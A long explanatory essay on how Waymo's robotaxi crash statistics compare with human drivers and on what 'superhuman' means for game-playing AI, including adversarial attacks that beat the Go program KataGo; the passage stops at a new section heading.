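Crash counts, unlike disengagement counts, do not depend on a test driver's judgement. But crashes are much rarer than disengagements, so a company's cars have to drive a very long way before their crash rate is reliable. Waymo's cars have driven far enough for most kinds of crash, and Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes the detailed mileage needed to calculate a rate.

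By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo puts its rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone at 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. Its figures for crashes with any reported injury are 0.67 and 3.77.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo supplies its own mileage figures, which include trips on which the car is empty. Its crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required from operators of automated cars since 2021. Until June 2025 the rules covered almost any physical contact, far more than human drivers report to the police. Waymo's main comparison with human drivers therefore covers only crashes in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. It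 counts these crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside the Waymo car. To identify serious crashes, Waymo requests police reports and counts crashes in which officers recorded an incapacitating injury or a death.

Waymo estimates the crash rate of human drivers from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven few miles. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because its own rate is the number of crashed Waymos divided by Waymo miles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing crashes by miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they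 are.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, which would make the true number about 47% higher than the number in police records (1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.47). Waymo applies this correction to the human rate for crashes with any injury, but not to the rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy an airbag. Without the correction, the human any-injury rate would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% figure is a national estimate and may not be accurate for the cities where it operates.

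Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. It divides each area into small map cells and calculates a human baseline

B = Σ wᵢhᵢ,

where hᵢ is the human crash rate in cell i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in that cell. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is three. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, its baseline becomes five. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day in the same way, although people crash more often late at night.

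The baseline covers everyone who drives in those places, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is useful for estimating how injuries change when a Waymo replaces an average driver, but it does not show that a Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. There is no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The age of the human-driven cars makes little difference to the comparison. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

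### The record by city and type of crash

The table gives injury crashes per million miles in each area. The last two columns show how many serious crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance and how many Waymo had. Both are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The baseline column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, people | Difference | Serious crashes, human baseline | Serious crashes, Waymo |
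|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 10 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 2 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 58 | 3 |

Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human rate varies more than threefold. The 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore mostly reflects the very high human rate there, and Waymo's injury rate is higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

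The largest gain is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with another vehicle and human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the peer-reviewed paper behind the method, found the same 96% at 56.7 million miles, so the advantage has held while the mileage has grown almost fivefold. Waymo also had fewer injury crashes than the human baseline in single-vehicle crashes (2 against 72), crashes with pedestrians (7 against 93) and crashes with cyclists (9 against 65).

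Waymo's weakest result is for front-to-rear crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, against a baseline of 169. These make up nearly half of its injury crashes, and in most of them the other driver probably ran into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, so the rate of these crashes may not fall much further while people drive most of the other vehicles.

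Some of the worst injuries in Waymo crashes have nothing to do with how the Waymo drove. In June 2026, an SUV hit a Waymo at high speed while it was stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to a federal crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If the police rated those injuries as incapacitating, the crash belongs in Waymo's serious category. The human baseline also includes blameless drivers, so counting such crashes doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the total is a poor measure of how often Waymo's software makes a dangerous mistake.

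### Three serious crashes instead of 58

The rate of 0.01 is based on only about three crashes. Waymo reports about 55 fewer serious crashes than the baseline, a reduction of 94.82%. If E is the number of crashes people would have had and O is the number Waymo had, then E − O ≈ 55 and O/E = 0.0518, so E is about 58 and O is about 3.

Rare events that happen independently follow a Poisson distribution. When the average number is μ, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is

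P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

For k = 0, this formula gives the chance of a desert race without a failure. If Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers do, μ would be 58 and the chance of three or fewer serious crashes would be about 2 in 10²¹, which is too small for luck to be a serious explanation.

The same formula gives a range for Waymo's true crash rate. If μ were 8.77, three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. If μ were 0.62, three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval is therefore 0.62 to 8.77 crashes, or 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. If the human baseline is exact, this interval corresponds to 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

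Zero serious crashes in a single city can be weak evidence that Waymo's taxis are safer than human drivers. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta, and they would have a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where the expected number is ten, that chance is below one in 10,000.

Missing data are a bigger worry than chance. If Waymo cannot get a police report before it publishes, it marks the crash as "unknown" in the serious category, so the total of three may be too low. Even ten missed crashes would still leave Waymo 78% below the baseline. Later data will add new cases. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports a crash in July, after the data end, in which a car struck a pedestrian in Los Angeles, swerved across the road and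 hit a Waymo.

### Why deaths take longer to judge

Waymo combines deaths with incapacitating injuries because it has not driven enough miles to judge deaths alone. In 2016 RAND, a US research institute, worked out how many miles that would take. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, about 1.09 for every 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same death rate F, the desert-race formula would put the chance of n miles without a death at e^(−Fn). This falls to 5%, the level needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower, at

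n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo was just short of that distance at the end of June 2026. It had already passed 4 million miles a week in February, and at that pace it would have covered the rest within days.

But the formula holds only if nobody has died, and at least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona. Waymo's cars did not start either crash, but both deaths count because RAND's death rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

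Each death raises the distance required. With one death, the numerator in the formula rises from 2.996 to 4.74, the average at which one or no deaths would occur 5% of the time. With two deaths, it rises to 6.30. The required distances are then about 435 million and 578 million miles. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths on average, and two or fewer would occur 43% of the time. On this evidence, Waymo's death rate could be well below the national average or more than twice that average.

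Showing a modest improvement takes many more miles. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% lower death rate. The paper criticizes RAND and others for relying on the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a criterion for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism does not affect the formula for a record without deaths, which does not need the Gaussian distribution.

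### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a separate comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Teoh and colleagues removed from Waymo's total the incidents that a person would not have reported, whereas Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human total.

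Three researchers read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. Of 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos on public roads, they kept 64, including 39 that they marked only as "maybe". That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

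The result depends heavily on these judgements. Counting all 372 incidents would have put Waymo's rate at 7.4 per million miles, over 80% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 they were confident about would have put it 88% below the human rate. They seem to have sorted the incidents sensibly. Across all the companies in the data, federal reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the incidents they rejected, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of those they accepted.

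Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. The San Francisco result is based on 25 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 38, and its 95% interval runs from 4% fewer to 58% fewer. In Austin, Waymo had about 3% more crashes, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven about 38 times as far in Austin.

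Much of the difference between 68% and Waymo's figures comes from crash severity. The 68% covers crashes of any severity that a person would report. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The mix of cities makes little difference, since weighting the human crash rates by the miles Waymo drove in each city only changes the 68% to 67%.

The methods disagree most in San Francisco, where *Rise of the machines* implies a 76% reduction in injury crashes and Waymo reports 90%. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area as their baseline, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate, and found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's baseline. Correcting for unreported injuries would raise the 1.27 only to about 1.87, so most of the gap presumably comes from Waymo's reweighting towards the districts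 where its taxis drive. That adjustment is reasonable in principle, since a taxi in the middle of San Francisco faces different risks from a car in the suburbs. But it makes the baseline several times higher, so 76% is the more cautious figure to quote.

The study is only partly independent of Waymo. Teoh and colleagues took the mileage from Waymo and judged each crash by the company's description, which was often partly redacted. Two of them had also written guidelines for such comparisons with Waymo researchers. The study is a preprint submitted to a journal. It is good evidence that Waymo's result does not depend on how Waymo handles unreported crashes, but it could not reveal an error in the mileage.

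It also raises a problem with injury counts, since the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes and fewer people were there to get hurt. Four-fifths of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with passengers. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% below the human baseline, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the result.

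The study also provides a better baseline for deaths than RAND's national average. On ordinary roads in the four urban areas, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars have been in two, the chance of two or fewer at the human rate is about 6%, which is encouraging but above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

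No such comparison is possible for other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes serious enough to report among the cars of Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, and 10 among those of Zoox. These counts can't be converted into crash rates without mileage, which companies do not have to report nationally. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. California's new rules require companies to report total mileage, so outsiders may at least be able to calculate rates there.

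### School buses

A driver can do something dangerous many times without hitting anyone. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be about to cross the road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a fault in which its cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on before it had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

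Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which the car drove on while a student was crossing the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo said it had updated the software in all affected cars by November 2025. The following month it filed a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update.

The update may not have worked. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and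 acts on it, and schools were closed for part of that period.

These violations affect Waymo's crash rate only if a car hits someone. Stopping for school buses guards against rare but terrible events, and even 271 million miles may contain too few of them for the crash rate to show that the precaution is failing.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's crash rates also don't reflect its trouble on freeways, because the comparison leaves freeways out. The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 times that its vehicles entered freeway construction zones that spring: one near Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It told NHTSA that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

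The problem returned after Waymo resumed freeway service. Its cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Three cars drove into roadworks on US 101 near San Francisco on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

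On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

Waymo replied that the 11 entries had caused no collisions or injuries, but so few entries are weak evidence of safety. If each entry had a chance p of ending in a collision, the chance of 11 without one would be (1 − p)¹¹, which stays above 5% until p reaches 24%. The record is therefore compatible with a collision in almost a quarter of such entries, in places where people may be working on foot. Waymo also repeated that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that comparison covers only surface streets.

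### Police signals and other gaps

Waymo filed a second recall of the same 4,488 vehicles on the same day, after a collision in May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The Waymo stopped at an officer's signal, but after passing traffic hid the officer from view, it moved forward and collided with another vehicle. A person would normally remember the instruction after losing sight of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. An earlier recall, in May, concerned cars that slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but might not stop.

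Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out some crashes that its cars help cause. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the company had not cleared that car for driverless freeway driving. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, and an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police databases leave out human drivers who set off a crash without being hit. The rule treats Waymo and human drivers alike, but it hides a risk that Understanding AI considers typical of Waymo's mistakes, which mostly come from stopping in the wrong place.

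Crash totals do not show whether a careful person would have avoided the crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In a statement included in AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*, Waymo said the car had detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Most people would probably have reacted more slowly, but an attentive driver might already have slowed to 10 mph on a street full of children. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough for its surroundings.

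The freeway incidents also cast doubt on the Poisson interval's assumption that crashes are independent. That is roughly true of human drivers, who each make their own mistakes, but every Waymo runs much the same software, so one fault can affect many cars at once. Seven of them made the same error on 18 May. If serious crashes can cluster like that, the interval of 85% to 99%, based on three crashes in 271 million miles, understates the uncertainty, particularly after a major software update or a move to a new kind of road.

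## Superhuman play at chess, Go and video games

While Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, developers of game-playing programs have often chosen a much stronger opponent and called a program that wins "superhuman". The word has meant something different in almost every game. In chess and Go, it first meant beating a champion in a match of five or six games, and later having a higher rating than any person. In old Atari video games, it meant outscoring one professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Games make convenient benchmarks because the rules are exact, the result is clear and a computer can play thousands of games overnight.

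### The Elo rating

The usual measure of strength in chess and Go is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a player with a rating of 2,800 against one with 2,600, the exponent is −0.5 and the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. After the game, each player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K sets how fast ratings move. With K = 10, the stronger player gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

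The same formula turns a result into a rating gap. A player who takes a share s of the game points is 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) rating points stronger than the opponent. This assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength, so if A is rated above B and B above C, A must be the favourite against C.

### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The machine examined up to 200 million positions a second. It followed possible moves and replies several turns ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula that programmers and chess experts had tuned by hand. It chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent would also choose well.

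Deep Blue's win over Kasparov was weak evidence that it was the better chess player, though many people took it as a sign that machines had begun to think. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of only 58 Elo points, and a slightly weaker player could easily win a match that short. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and IBM retired the machine without a rematch. Chess software on an ordinary computer now beats every human player. Deep Blue's method did not work for Go, because a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and nobody could write a good formula for scoring positions.

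DeepMind's AlphaGo learned this judgement instead. One neural network learned to propose promising moves, first from human games and then by playing against itself. Another learned to estimate who would win from a given position, and a search algorithm used both networks to decide which lines of play to explore. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Many experts had expected such a win to take another decade, and they inferred from it that a program could acquire something like a player's intuition. AlphaGo played poorly after one unexpected move in the game it lost, an early sign that its judgement was uneven.

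AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, did without human games. It started with only the rules and learned by reinforcement learning from games against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out how the search works in programs of this type. It adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. To decide where to look next, it walks down the tree from the current position, and at each of its own turns it follows the move c with the highest value of

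V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions already explored after that move, and π(c) is the probability that the network gives the move. S is the total number of positions explored from this point, S(c) is the number explored after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to positions with high estimated values, while the second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has barely explored. At the opponent's turns, the search follows the moves that look worst for the program. When the search reaches its limit, the program usually plays the move it has explored most.

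AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading chess program. This put it about 52 Elo points ahead. DeepMind used the same training method to master Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but it trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. People saw AlphaZero as a step towards general intelligence because the method worked for all three games, though it still needed the exact rules of each. Measuring how well a program plays a game it has never encountered requires a different test.

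### Atari and the human-normalised score

The Atari benchmark tests one method on many games. A program plays old console games, usually a set of 57, and tries to score as many points as possible. Points in different games are not comparable, so researchers convert them into a human-normalised score:

(agent − random) / (human − random),

where "agent" is the program's score, "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random and "human" is the human baseline. A result of 0% is no better than random play, and 100% matches the person.

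DeepMind's DQN, which learned from the screen image and the score, made the benchmark famous in 2015. In Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, random play scored 1.7 points, the human tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN therefore beat random play by 399.5 points and the tester beat it by 30.1, which gives DQN a normalised score of about 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of steps before scoring, the tester scored 4,367 and DQN scored 0, the same as random play, so its normalised score was 0%. DQN's mean over the two games is about 660%, far above the human level of 100%, even though it did no better than random play in one of them.

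Researchers often report the median instead of the mean, which a few enormous scores can inflate. But the median of 57 games is the 29th-highest result, so a program could fail completely at 28 games without lowering it. Counting the games in which a program beats the baseline is more informative. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its Agent57 beat the baseline in all 57.

The human baseline came from a tester who played each game about 20 times, for no more than five minutes at a time, after about two hours of practice. DQN had the equivalent of about 38 days of play. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on the same scale and found that the median record scored about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of about 200%. A program that scores 200% in a game where the record is 4,400% has covered less than 5% of the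 distance from random play to the record.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) used world records to dispute the 2020 claim, arguing that programs were still far from superhuman. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counts the games in which a program at least equals the record. This standard is stricter, but it compares programs with a different kind of player. A record may be the best of many attempts by a specialist in a single game, while the tester is closer to a competent beginner.

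Another fault of the original Atari benchmark was that the games had no randomness, so a program could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Testers first tried to fix this by leaving the controls alone for a random time at the start. A later correction, "sticky actions", makes the console randomly repeat the previous action instead of the one the program has just chosen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested sticky actions, which give the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the program's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Without sticky actions, the Brute, a program that relies on the games being predictable, scored 6,909 points in Asterix, almost twice DQN's 3,501. With them, the Brute fell to 308 points and DQN only to 3,123. *Dopamine* (2018) describes a software toolkit for such experiments that turns sticky actions on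 by default. It found that they usually lower scores but leave Rainbow ahead of DQN, so the games' predictability did not invalidate every earlier comparison.

### AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the question of speed

Unlike chess and Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 run in real time and hide part of the map, so players must act quickly as well as plan well.

In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft players, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Players build an economy and an army, and each controls one of three races. Every game in these matches used the same map and the same race, which was not the one Wünsch normally played. AlphaStar also received information about all visible units at once, whereas a person sees only the part of the map on the screen. In January 2019 a version that had to move a camera around the map lost a live game to Komincz.

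DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Critics replied that the average was misleading because professionals inflate their counts by clicking repeatedly out of habit, while nearly every action by AlphaStar had a purpose. Its rate also rose far above its average during battles. In one game it attacked Komincz from several sides at once, moving damaged units out of danger with a precision that people can't match and that can win games even with a mediocre plan.

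DeepMind's later version addressed much of this criticism. It used a camera view, could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and played all three races against anonymous opponents on the public European server. It finished above 99.8% of ranked players. This is better evidence of strategy than the 5–0 wins, but the cap did not limit the accuracy of its actions, and the best professionals were still stronger.

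OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. It lost both of its exhibition games against professionals in August 2018, then beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes and excluded some ways of controlling extra units. The program received the game state as numbers instead of screen images. OpenAI had slowed its reactions from 80 milliseconds to about 200, which is still quick for a person making a decision in a fight.

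OpenAI let the public play Dota 2 against its program OpenAI Five for four days, and the program won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. That rules out luck, but coordination and timing may account for much of its success. Researchers could test this directly by keeping the program's strategy the same, adding delay and inaccuracy to its actions in steps, and measuring how quickly its win rate falls. In physical games, though, a robot's speed and accuracy are part of what the contest is supposed to measure.

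### An opponent built to beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program of the AlphaZero type that is stronger than AlphaGo. Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. In normal self-play both sides learn, but here KataGo stayed fixed and only the attacker learned. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, instead of assuming that its opponent would play as it would. It could run the network on any position but could not inspect the network's internal numbers.

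The attacker started from random play and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it first faced early, weak versions. Once it won more than half its games against one version, it moved on to a stronger one. The researchers later let KataGo search more positions per move and raised the required win rate to 75%.

The first attacker won by tricking KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early and ending the game while behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Because these wins could be dismissed as a technicality, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, and the researchers then trained a new one.

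The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

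The attacker is nevertheless a bad Go player. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, shows Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beating it convincingly. Winning 97.3% of games corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points over KataGo, which at that setting is much stronger than every human professional. A single rating for each player therefore cannot describe these results, because it would rank the attacker as the strongest Go player in the world even though it loses to a novice.

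People could also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned it from the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the positions rarely arise in human games, but a simple strategy produces them reliably. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs the same way.

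### Why the average hid the weakness

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of these games, often until one move before it lost the ring. KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A group of stones survives only while it has liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time, so an easy way to count liberties is for each stone to pass a running total to the next. This works for a line or a branching shape. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so the group looks safer than it is.

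Wu supported this by editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the rest of the fight intact, the misjudgement went away. He was a little over 70% confident in the general account, and estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than one game in a thousand.

That rarity explains how a very high average can coexist with a gross error. If q is the share of games that contain such a ring, KataGo's overall rate of losing is

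q × (loss rate with a ring) + (1 − q) × (loss rate without one).

If a ring of stones appears in only 0.1% of games, losing all of those games raises KataGo's loss rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice in a rating. Self-play training also does almost nothing to correct the mistake, because it optimizes the same average result. The attacker does not change KataGo's skill, but raises the share of games with a ring from nearly zero to nearly all. Champions could not have revealed the problem by playing normally, because their games contain mostly positions that KataGo plays well.

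### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, an attacker looked for a weakness in KataGo and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly, because Wu's explanation depends on information moving between neighbouring points. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won with a ring. It combines results from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues and *Beyond the Board*,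 a summary of the defence work.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on more rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on more rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more rings | 65,536 | 56% |
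| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows don't form a precise ranking. The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but none taught it to handle rings in general. Each version learned to beat the attackers it had faced, but lost to a new one whose ring differed in size or in the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a person. The transformer's failure suggests that the network design is not the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose.

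They also found a new weakness that involves no ring. In this "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack worked in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but much less often when it searched more deeply.

Finding attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing power as the defence, so methods that find failures with less computing power could help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which searches, without training an attacker, for situations in which a program fails.

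KataGo also played a public match in July 2026 against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, in each game because, he said, "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He lost the first game and won the next two. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, enough to consider about 26,000 variations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

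The press accounts describe Shin protecting his territory and choosing his fights, and don't mention rings. The match therefore gives a rough measure of the gap in ordinary play. It is rough because a player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Shin told The Korea Times (in *Humans strike back*, 2026) that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He is the world's best player and needed a two-stone start against KataGo, although an amateur who knew about the rings had beaten one version of it after giving it nine stones.

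### Whether human experts are any different

One reply is that human experts have blind spots too. A commenter on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* compares the rings to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone. Nobody has tested a human champion as thoroughly as Wang and colleagues tested KataGo. In the discussion with Wu, another commenter imagines playing millions of games against a simulated copy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen to find a line that beats him. Such a line may well exist. Chess professionals already do something similar on a small scale when they use computers to look for weaknesses in an opponent's favourite openings.

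This is a fair objection to the idea that people play soundly in every position. But a champion who lost to a strange strategy would remember it, and others would hear about it, whereas a fixed program keeps losing until someone retrains it. KataGo's mistake is also elementary by human standards. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the ring, while KataGo kept losing to new versions of it after training on many examples.

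In Scientific American, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". That seems the most accurate way to use the word "superhuman". Professionals who study with KataGo mostly need it to be superhuman on average, but someone who bet on it against all comers would need it to be superhuman even in the worst cases.

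## Playing games never seen before

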